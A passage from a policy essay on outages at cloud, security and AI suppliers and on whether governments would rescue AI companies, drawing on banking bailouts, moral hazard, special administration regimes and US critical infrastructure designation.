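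The US Transportation Department investigated how Delta treated its passengers, and a congressional committee questioned a CrowdStrike executive, who apologised. CrowdStrike's share price fell by about a third in the weeks after the failure but recovered within months, and the company reported a customer retention rate of 97 percent for the quarter that ended in October. Replacing security software on every computer is a large job, and many customers may have thought CrowdStrike was unlikely to repeat the mistake.

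### AWS in Virginia, October 2025

Many of AWS's own services rely on a database called DynamoDB. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, computers trying to reach DynamoDB in the Virginia region could no longer get an address for it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

AWS runs three independent copies of the program that keeps these addresses up to date, so that the work continues if one fails. That night one copy fell far behind. It had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but before it installed that list, another copy installed a much newer one. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its own. The other copy, which was clearing out old lists, deleted the list now in use and left the address blank.

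Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but the wider outage lasted until that afternoon. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while the database was unreachable. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, the attempts timed out and it tried again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but customers could not launch new servers normally until 1:50 p.m.

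AWS puts the disruption at about 14.5 hours, while ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts it at more than 15 and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. The AI search company Perplexity also went down, although nothing was wrong with its models. Callers to companies using Amazon's call-centre software heard busy tones or silence.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could use those, though the copies lagged behind the data in Virginia. But some services also failed outside Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because a defect made the software check their login details with a system in Virginia. AWS's customer support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked people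 out because one of its components returned invalid data.

AWS apologised, turned off the faulty address system worldwide until it could fix it, and promised further tests. Neither AWS nor its customers seem to have received government aid. The outage was probably too short for customers to need emergency loans, and once engineers had found the cause, they could repair the software without replacing buildings or equipment.

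### Iranian strikes on AWS in the Gulf, March 2026

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and efforts to put out fires caused water damage, according to an AWS statement quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

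A cloud region normally has several "availability zones", separate data centres that back one another up. The UAE region had three, and the strikes disabled two at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that recovery plans failed where they relied on other zones in the region. Using separate buildings protects against a fire in one of them, but an air campaign can hit them all.

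*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages at banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software. Customers with usable copies of their data recovered by moving to AWS data centres in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* lists the ride-hailing company Careem, the food delivery company Talabat and the trading app Sarwa among those back in service within days. EnterpriseAM restored its own website the same way, and its staff replaced missing material by hand from copies in the office.

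The effect on banks is harder to pin down. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app was down for 48 hours and its contact centre was disrupted, but branches, cash machines, web banking and corporate services kept working. Khan (2026), in *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*, notes that the bank gave no cause, though the timing and its reference to "unlikely extreme situations" make a link with AWS plausible. Customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank and Emirates NBD also had trouble with digital services. Yet on 5 March, the day after Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its app, the governor of the central bank said banks were serving customers "without disruption nationwide", according to the Central Bank of the UAE's *The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable* (2026). A central bank has good reason to reassure depositors in wartime, so Abu Dhabi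 Commercial Bank's apology is better evidence of what happened.

Regulation had also obstructed the best fallback, because the UAE normally requires banks to keep customer data inside the country. After the strikes, the central bank temporarily let banks move some of it abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). This protected the service without protecting the supplier, at little expense. It would have been more useful before the attack, when banks could have copied their data abroad in an orderly way. The central bank later offered banks access to cash and looser capital rules, but The National's *Live updates* (2026) describes that package as a response to the war in general.

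AWS advised customers to leave the region, suspended billing there and expected repairs to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. In September it said it could not recover data held only in one of the three UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, also reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other regions. The rest may have lost data permanently, which did not happen in Virginia.

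The strikes did Amazon little financial harm. DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) puts the cost at less than half a percent of the $42.2 billion that AWS took in during the second quarter alone. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS grew by 28 percent in the quarter of the strikes, its fastest growth in 15 quarters. Many customers who left the Gulf data centres moved to other AWS data centres rather than to rivals, so they still depended on the same supplier.

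This case is more closely tied to AI than the others, because the US military ran Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target because of its military role. In DroneXL's view, the data centres were partly targets of opportunity. The strikes are evidence that an enemy can destroy a layer of the AI supply chain, but not that they stopped an AI system, because it is not known whether they affected any military computing.

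The UAE is redesigning a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building it with American partners. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials expect to spread most of the campus over several sites and are considering underground buildings, missile interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Air defences would protect the supplier's property, but dispersal would also help users by making it harder to knock out everything at once.

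### Outages of AI services

Several AI services have also failed since 2025. On 10 June 2025 ChatGPT and the OpenAI models that other companies build on had problems for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the problems to a routine operating-system update that cut many of its AI chips off from the network. At the peak, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and 25 percent of requests from other companies' software failed. The outage was partial, so an application that resent a failed request would often have got an answer.

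On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people. An oversized file had crashed Cloudflare's software. The file supplied data to a machine-learning system that detects bots, but the fault was an ordinary software error. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Someone who paid for Claude as a fallback for ChatGPT, and used both through their websites, could have lost access to both even if the models themselves were working.

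A less obvious failure at Anthropic lasted longer. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different kind of request. Anthropic's tests did not catch the problem promptly, and the company took weeks to find and fix all three bugs. A hospital can plan for a tool that stops, because staff will notice and switch to the fallback, but they may keep using a tool that still runs and gives worse answers.

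In 2026 an outage at Microsoft interrupted its AI assistant, Copilot, along with its email and meeting software (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Without Copilot, office workers would normally write and send their own emails, but they had lost email as well.

None of these failures caused much documented harm to essential services. The accounts that OpenAI, Cloudflare and Anthropic published describe technical faults and failed requests, but no cancelled operations, missed payments or grounded aircraft. This is only weak evidence that the effects were small, because the companies could not see most of their customers' work and the customers had little reason to publicise their losses. But it fits the evidence that few essential services currently need a general-purpose model from one hour to the next. The failures of claims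 software and security software did far more documented damage.

### The outages of November 2026

The Copilot outage began on 11 November 2026 and was the first in a series that many people blamed on AI. Microsoft traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause. On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. The next day Apple and the hotel company Marriott had problems, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network that carries classified information.

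The government and the companies said there was no evidence that these failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Hackers did break into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. No one has identified a common supplier either, so the outages are not known to be a common-cause failure. Large organisations often have outages, and several can happen in the same week by chance.

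Some evidence links the NSA outage indirectly to AI. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, and organisations were hurrying to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this work, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said its network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both explanations could be true if the maintenance consisted of installing fixes.

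Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, relays a report that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI caused the outages in aviation and banking. The public explanations don't establish that. Microsoft's defective fix dated from the summer, before the PHP alert, and JPMorgan attributed its delays to a bug without saying what had introduced it. Among the official statements reported by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, only Clayton's, about the NSA, ties a particular outage to the rush to fix flaws.

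AI could indirectly cause many organisations' systems to fail at once, even if no supplier goes down. Suppose an AI tool finds a flaw in software that 10,000 organisations use. All of them have to install the correction before criminals exploit the flaw, so they have less time to test it. If the correction clashes with a common piece of equipment, many of them will fail in the same week. Waiting would spread out the failures but leave everyone open to attack for longer. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects more outages of this kind as AI agents find more flaws. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, writes that the frightening part of the outages was that no attacker was involved.

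People were alarmed before the cause of the disruptions had been explained. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that the disruptions set off panic buying. Politicians may therefore face pressure to protect "AI infrastructure" even after failures that were not an AI supplier's fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already called in August for the United States to designate AI as critical infrastructure.

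### Whom did governments protect?

In the four largest cases, governments mostly helped users or tried to keep the service going.

| Case | Relation to AI | Help for users | Help for the service | Help for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare | Analogy from payments | About $3.3 billion in advances to providers | Faster switching to rival clearinghouses | None known; privacy investigation |
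| CrowdStrike | Analogy from security software | Investigation of Delta's treatment of passengers | None known | None known; questioning in Congress |
| AWS in Virginia | Analogy from cloud computing; some AI companies lost service | None known | None known | None known |
| AWS in the Gulf | Damage to data centres that AI can run on; effect on AI unknown | None specific to the outage | Permission for banks to move data abroad | Air defences under consideration for a different company's AI campus |

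Help went to users in two cases and to the service in two. The only protection for a supplier was physical, and it was for a future campus rather than for AWS. This counts against the idea that a government must save the company in an emergency to save the service. CMS could keep hospitals open by lending to them directly, and the UAE's central bank could keep banks running by changing a rule, so neither had to give the supplier money or excuse it from an investigation.

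Four cases are a small sample, though, and by continuing to buy from these suppliers, customers gave them much of the protection that governments did not. CrowdStrike kept nearly all of its business, and AWS grew faster after its data centres burned. UnitedHealth, CrowdStrike and Amazon could also pay for their own repairs, so no government had to choose between rescuing a shared supplier and losing its service.

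## Why would a government rescue a supplier it cannot replace?

When a supplier runs out of money, the government must either pay to keep the company running or risk its customers losing the service. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly in banking. Their explanation for rescues applies even if ministers dislike the company and owe it nothing.

### Why a promise not to pay is hard to keep

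Suppose the collapse of an AI supplier would cost society $100 billion in postponed treatment, fraud and lost business, and a rescue would cost taxpayers $10 billion. Beforehand, the government does best to promise that it will never pay for a rescue, because a supplier that believes the promise will take more care. Once the supplier is out of money, the promise can do no more good, and the government will pay the $10 billion to avoid losing $100 billion. The supplier's managers and lenders can work this out years in advance, so the promise never makes them more careful.

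Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. A government may say it won't pay for flood defences there, but people build anyway because they expect it to pay once the houses exist, and it does.

Suppose a rescue costs 10. If customers can move quickly to a substitute, the supplier's failure might do only 8 of damage to society. The government then does better by refusing, and the supplier should expect it to refuse even if it never promised to. If the failure would do 100 of damage, a government worried about its reputation might still refuse, but only if it thought a rescue would encourage more than 90 of extra damage later.

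Several campaigners still want politicians to promise not to rescue AI companies. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to reject public funds for the industry "under any circumstance". Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that the party could build a lasting majority by refusing a bailout. If they are right, politicians who approved a rescue would lose votes as well as spend public money, so they would be more likely to refuse. But voters might also punish a government that let hospitals lose an essential service.

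Even a law against rescues may not prevent one, because a legislature can change it within days. On 29 September 2008 the US House of Representatives voted down a bill to create a $700 billion rescue fund for the financial system. The Dow Jones share index fell by 7 percent that day, and the House passed an amended version of the bill on 3 October.

A supplier benefits from being hard to replace, because that strengthens its claim to a rescue. If it helps its customers keep a tested alternative, its failure would do less harm and the government would have less reason to save it.

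### How the expectation of rescue encourages risk

Expecting a rescue can lead a supplier to take risks it would otherwise reject, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a supplier is considering a risky plan, such as borrowing heavily to build data centres it may not be able to fill. The plan brings in 6 whatever happens, but there is a 10 percent chance that it also causes a loss of 80. Its expected result is 6 − 0.1 × 80 = −2, so a sensible owner would reject it. If the owner expects the government to cover the loss, the expected result becomes +6, and the supplier goes ahead.

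| | Supplier's expected result | Public's expected result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Rescue covers half the loss | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| Rescue covers the whole loss | +6 | −8 | −2 |

The plan is equally bad for society in every row, because a rescue only changes who pays. The plan becomes profitable for the supplier once the government covers more than a quarter of the loss, so even a partial rescue can tempt it.

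Wiping out the owners in a rescue, as is often proposed, removes the moral hazard only if lenders believe that they could lose money too. Suppose the owners have only 50 invested, so that lenders would bear the other 30 of the loss. Lenders who expect no rescue will charge an extra 3 for the risk (10 percent of 30), and the owners' expected result is 6 − 5 − 3 = −2, as before. If lenders expect the government to repay them, they won't charge the extra 3. The owners then expect to gain 1, so they take the risk even though they would lose everything if it went wrong.

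An AI company could also gamble on safety, for example by cutting its tests short to save 6 and accepting a 10 percent chance of a flaw that costs 80. The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?* compares AI labs to a bank that gambled until regulators had to save it, and raises the concern that the public would have to rescue the labs after either a financial collapse or a serious flaw in a model. However, a company that expects others to bear the harm from its product has a reason to skimp on testing even if no one would rescue it. Expecting a rescue strengthens that reason by removing the fear that a disaster would also destroy the company.

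### What happened in banking

The rescue of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, made the phrase "too big to fail" famous. The bank had grown quickly into one of the largest lenders to US businesses, partly by buying loans from a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. In May 1984 large depositors, many of them abroad, began withdrawing their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally covered up to $100,000 per depositor, but promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors in full. It later put in $1 billion for 80 percent of the company, took over bad loans and replaced senior managers. The rescue protected the parent company's bondholders from any loss, though shareholders eventually lost their whole investment. It cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

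Officials feared that Continental's failure would bring down other banks, since nearly 2,300 had money there. Congressional staff later estimated that 27 of those banks would have become insolvent if Continental's creditors had lost 60 percent of their money, but that a 10 percent loss would have made none insolvent. The FDIC's final loss was only about 3 percent of Continental's assets. A disorderly failure might have cost more, but officials probably overestimated the danger. They had days to decide and could not know how large the loss would be. A government in that position compares the cost of rescue with the worst outcome it can imagine, so a supplier whose importance nobody has measured may get help it doesn't need.

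In September 1984 the regulator of national banks told Congress that the government would not let the 11 largest fail. Investors valued this assurance. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that those banks' shares then rose by a little over 1 percent relative to the market.

On 15 September 2008, during the financial crisis, the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and lending between financial firms seized up. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG in return for nearly 80 percent of the company. Support for AIG grew to about $182 billion, which the government recovered with a profit of nearly $23 billion.

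People still disagree about what the 2008 rescues cost. The Congressional Budget Office put the net cost of the $700 billion fund at about $31 billion, since the government spent only part of it and got most of that back. Lucas (2019), in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts*, estimated that the wider set of US rescues, including those of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, cost about $500 billion. She counted the value of the risk that taxpayers took on, whether or not losses followed. Her approach is the better guide to moral hazard, because a free guarantee is worth something to a bank even if the bank never uses it.

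#### The borrowing advantage of large banks

A bank that is too big to fail should be able to borrow at lower interest if lenders expect the government to rescue it. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that this advantage was worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest US banks and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found less clear evidence that year. All 42 of its statistical models showed large banks borrowing more cheaply than smaller banks of similar risk in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed the large banks paying more from 2011 to 2013.

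Large banks can also borrow cheaply because their bonds are easy to trade, and researchers disagree about how much of the advantage this explains. Most of the GAO's models predicted that the advantage would return if banks became as risky as they were in 2008. An implicit guarantee may therefore barely affect interest rates during calm years, when regulators have the most time to deal with it.

#### Reforms and Credit Suisse

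After 2008, regulators made the largest banks raise more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Banks also had to issue bonds that lose value if the bank fails and write plans for their own closure. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave officials a procedure for taking over a failing financial company, dismissing its managers and imposing losses on shareholders and creditors.

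Credit Suisse's near-collapse in March 2023 tested the reforms. Customers had withdrawn 138 billion Swiss francs from the bank in the last quarter of 2022. Swiss officials had a plan ready that would have wiped out the shareholders and turned bonds into new capital. Instead, they arranged a sale to its rival UBS, with a government guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses and another for 100 billion francs of emergency loans. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs while holders of 16 billion francs of risky bonds got nothing, although shareholders normally take losses before bondholders. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the bond write-off was unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

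Swiss ministers argued that using the closure plan for Credit Suisse could have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board reviewed the case later in 2023 and concluded that the plan could have worked. Taxpayers lost nothing, since UBS gave up the guarantees that August. The case still supports the time-inconsistency argument, because officials spent years preparing to impose losses and then chose a rescue that looked safer when the crisis came. The rescue also left Switzerland with one giant bank instead of two, which will make it harder to refuse the next one.

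### Operational and financial importance

A company can be too important to fail for two different reasons. It has operational importance if users would come to harm without its service, and financial importance if its collapse would seriously hurt investors and lenders. Large banks tend to have both, but an AI supplier may have only one. A small software company could run every ambulance dispatcher's AI tool and owe almost nothing. Nvidia's failure, by contrast, would interrupt few services at first but cost shareholders an enormous amount.

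The remedies also differ. A second supplier protects a hospital, but not a pension fund that has lent money to build the first supplier's data centres.

AI's financial importance has grown quickly. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and finds that stress in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank expects large cloud and technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts these companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. An earlier Bank article, *All chips in!*, cites a McKinsey forecast that AI data centres will need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030, with debt likely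 to fund a growing share.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* explains how trouble at OpenAI could spread. Daleep Singh, an economist at the investment firm PGIM, argued that Microsoft and Meta are rushing to buy chips because they fear being left behind. If OpenAI got into trouble, that fear would fade, perhaps half of the spending would stop, and loans secured on chips would become riskier. Singh still doubted that the government would step in.

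The US Treasury's public and private views seem to differ. Raw Story's *Trump continues pushing for AI despite report warning of its dire risks* (2026) relays a report by the news outlet NOTUS on a leaked internal document, in which Treasury analysts warned of "significant risk" to the economy. Ruberry's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (2026) reports that in October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of "systemic" risk from the AI boom. A Treasury secretary has reason to sound calm, so Bessent's public remark is weak evidence of what he would do in a crisis.

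In November President Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, and the company's shares soared. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry. "Bailout" is an exaggeration, since changing a chief executive does not cover a company's losses. But the president did intervene in a private supplier whose share price moves the whole market, even though no hospital or bank was about to lose a service.

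#### The finances of the leading suppliers

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). By the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). In a January 2026 letter to Sam Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) put the company's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. She added that its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, so an OpenAI failure would hurt lenders even if OpenAI owed them little.

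Anthropic has had an easier time raising money. It sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November 2026, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it. Google, the other leading developer, can pay for its models from advertising profits. A loss of confidence in AI would therefore threaten some leading developers much more than others.

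### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that a government guarantee could make borrowing much cheaper and "increase the loan-to-value", according to the Oregon television station KTVZ. Loan-to-value is the share of a purchase that a lender will fund. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, Friar replied "Exactly". Warren later quoted that reply to the company.

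The borrowing advantage Friar described is the one a too-big-to-fail bank has. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and a lender will fund 70 percent of it at 9 percent interest. The owners put in $3 billion and pay $630 million a year in interest. With a federal guarantee, the lender might fund 90 percent at 5 percent. The owners would put in $1 billion and pay $450 million a year. They would also lose much less if nobody wanted the data centre.

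Hours later, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (ITPro, *Governments should not pick winners or losers*). The next day, Altman wrote in a post that the company did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025).

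Warren was not persuaded and pointed to requests OpenAI had already made. Nine days before Friar spoke, the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane (2025), had written to the White House asking it to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers of equipment such as electrical transformers. The tax credit would have directly cut OpenAI's data centre costs, but the loan guarantees were for other companies, so Altman's denial was consistent with the letter. Although a tax credit is public support, it does not create the same moral hazard, because the government pays whether the project succeeds or fails.

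David Sacks, the White House adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major model developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Sacks's reason is more useful than the promise. If rivals can take over, society loses 8 when a developer fails, and a government's refusal to rescue it is credible. The Pentagon's experience with Claude supports the view that rivals can take over within months. It is less certain that they could do so within days, because they may lack the spare computing capacity to serve the largest developer's customers. His argument also covers only operational importance. A rival can serve a bankrupt company's customers,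 but it won't repay that company's lenders, and whatever made investors abandon one developer would probably make them wary of the others.

Since then the administration has become more open to owning shares in AI companies. In June 2026 Trump spoke of making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The government already held stakes in Intel and IBM, but it had no legal mechanism for taking one in OpenAI, according to Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Altman suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their shares to US public funds, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Asked in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might" (Stan,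 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A 5 percent public stake would give taxpayers a share of the gains to set against the losses they might have to cover, which is fairer than covering losses alone. It would do little to reduce moral hazard, because the private owners would still keep 95 percent of the profit from a gamble. It would also give the government a reason to protect the share price. At Anthropic's first-day valuation, the stake would have been worth nearly $90 billion, and any regulator who restricted the company's models would have reduced the value of public property.

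### Why AI suppliers may not need a rescue

A bank can fail in a weekend because it owes depositors their money on demand but has lent most of it out in long-term loans. Each depositor has a reason to withdraw before the others. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. An AI supplier's customers have no comparable deposits. When they leave, the company loses future income, but it usually takes months to fail, and the government can use that time to arrange something better than a bailout.

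An AI supplier's main assets can also remain usable if it fails. A new owner can copy and run a model's weights, and a data centre can keep operating after its tenant goes bankrupt. When WorldCom, one of the largest US telephone and internet companies, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 after an accounting fraud, its network kept running. Shareholders lost their entire investment, and the company emerged from bankruptcy under a new name in 2004.

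Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, sees no parallel between banks and technology giants, and calls failure a key characteristic of Silicon Valley. Zitron, in *AI Isn't Too Big To Fail*, compares $178.5 billion of US data-centre credit deals in 2025 with nearly $9 trillion of US mortgages in 2008, which banks had repackaged and bet on many times over. He argues that a collapse of AI companies would hurt the stock market, as the dot-com crash did, but would not bring down the financial system.

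The gap has narrowed since Zitron wrote. The hyperscalers' AI bonds for 2026 alone exceed his figure for 2025. But the Bank of England's $4 trillion covers all the debts and commitments of some of the world's most profitable companies, so it is not closely comparable to mortgages that many borrowers could never repay. A partial test came in November 2026, when companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank found only limited effects on other markets. A fall in share prices mostly hurts people who chose to own shares and is less likely to cause a chain of defaults than an equal loss on borrowed money.

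These are good reasons to expect an AI company's failure to be slower and less contagious than a bank's, but they do not rule out a rescue. General Motors had no depositors, yet in 2009 the US Treasury put about $50 billion into it to protect jobs and parts makers, and lost about $11 billion. OpenAI also depends on investors roughly as a bank depends on depositors. Warren's letter quotes a Wall Street Journal article that described OpenAI's strategy as needing "near-constant fundraising to keep the startup alive". If investors refused the next round, the company could operate only until its cash ran out.

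### Saving the service while the owners lose

Bankruptcy law already separates a business from its owners to some extent. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, creditors generally have to stop seizing assets while the company keeps operating, and a court can approve new loans that rank ahead of old debts. The company can then sell the working parts of the business. Shareholders are paid last and usually get nothing.

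Ordinary bankruptcy may not be enough to keep services running if the company has no money for next week's bills. The British construction and services company Carillion was in that position in January 2018, when it had about 420 contracts with public bodies, including hospitals, schools and prisons. Ministers refused to bail it out. A public official took charge of the liquidation, and the government paid to keep essential services going while other contractors took them over. The National Audit Office estimated the cost to taxpayers at £148 million. Shareholders lost everything, and lenders and many small suppliers lost heavily.

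Britain has a more formal arrangement for energy suppliers. When a small one fails, the regulator normally moves its customers to a rival within days. Bulb had more than 1.5 million customers when it failed in November 2021, too many for a rival to take on while gas prices were very high. A court put it into special administration, in which administrators run a failed company to protect its customers, with government money if necessary. The customers' supply was not interrupted, and Octopus Energy took them over about a year later. Saving a service without saving its owners can still be expensive. Official forecasters at one point expected the process to cost £6.5 billion, though the eventual bill was much smaller.

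A similar procedure for an AI supplier might start with a court appointing an administrator to take control of the model weights, customer contracts and computing leases. The government would lend enough to pay the cloud bills and the engineers who keep the service running. The administrator could stop training new models and halt construction, so running the service should cost much less than running the whole company. Customers would have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to move elsewhere. The administrator would then sell the model or close it, and the government would recover its loan before older lenders received anything.

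Some parts of the rescue would be harder than they were at Bulb. A home gets gas through the same pipes whichever company supplies it, but a hospital's AI tool may depend on one particular model. Perhaps only a few engineers could keep that model working safely, and rivals would be trying to hire them. Special-purpose companies own many of the data centres, and they would want to rent the computers to someone else if the supplier stopped paying. The most likely buyer could be a competitor, and that sale would leave fewer suppliers the next time one failed, as the sale of Credit Suisse left fewer banks. The administrator would also need the power to restrict or withdraw the model if it proved dangerous, even though that would lower the sale price.

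No country seems to have a special administration regime written for AI suppliers. A government could still improvise, as Britain did with Carillion, but it would first have to find out who owns the weights, who controls the computers and which customers would be harmed if the service stopped. If it couldn't do that before the supplier ran out of money, lending to the existing company would be the quickest way to keep the service running, and the owners would probably keep some of their shares.

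## Should AI be designated critical infrastructure?

To keep an AI service running without rescuing its owners, a government needs to find out beforehand who relies on it. The United States usually assigns officials this task by designating an industry as a critical infrastructure sector. It has 16 such sectors, including energy, healthcare and financial services, but not AI. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the president to add AI. This designation is unrelated to the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label for Anthropic.

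### What designation does in US law

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001, but presidents decide which sectors to designate. President Biden kept the existing 16 in an April 2024 directive, NSM-22. *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) points out that a later administration can change or rescind that directive without Congress. A president could therefore add AI by directive, and a successor could remove it.

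Each sector has a lead agency that assesses its risks, works with its companies and plans for emergencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates the whole system and leads eight sectors. It has begun a list of "Systemically Important Entities", whose disruption could cause cascading harm across the country. The list is meant to help the government set priorities, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. For AI, the planning might be the most useful part of designation, because an agency would have to find out which essential services depend on the same AI supplier.

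Companies in a designated sector also get a regular forum for talking to officials. DHS abolished the old system of councils in March 2025 and replaced it in July 2026 with one called ANCHOR-CI. The councils can meet in private, but the public can still request their records under freedom-of-information law, according to *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion piece by a former CISA employee. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that designation can also bring free help, including incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence.

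Most of this is voluntary. In NSM-22, Biden told agencies to set minimum security requirements using their existing regulatory powers, and to propose new powers where those were not enough. A designation would not give an agency power over AI developers if it had none already, which is presumably why Americans for Responsible Innovation separately asks Congress to grant authority to set security standards.

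The group also says that designation would make AI companies report cyber incidents under a 2022 law. That law gives covered companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, but the duty starts only once CISA finishes the detailed rule. In May 2026, CISA was still holding meetings about the scope of the rule it had proposed two years earlier (CISA, 2026). Large AI developers might have to report even without designation, as part of the existing information technology sector.

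Designation does not entitle a company to a bailout. Banking was already a designated sector in 2008, when the government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt and the Federal Reserve used its own lending powers to save AIG. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the lead agency to be able to coordinate financing, faster permits and use of the Defense Production Act to secure supply chains and speed up construction. These powers would support building rather than cover debts, but an agency that had spent years helping a company expand might find it hard to recommend letting it fail.

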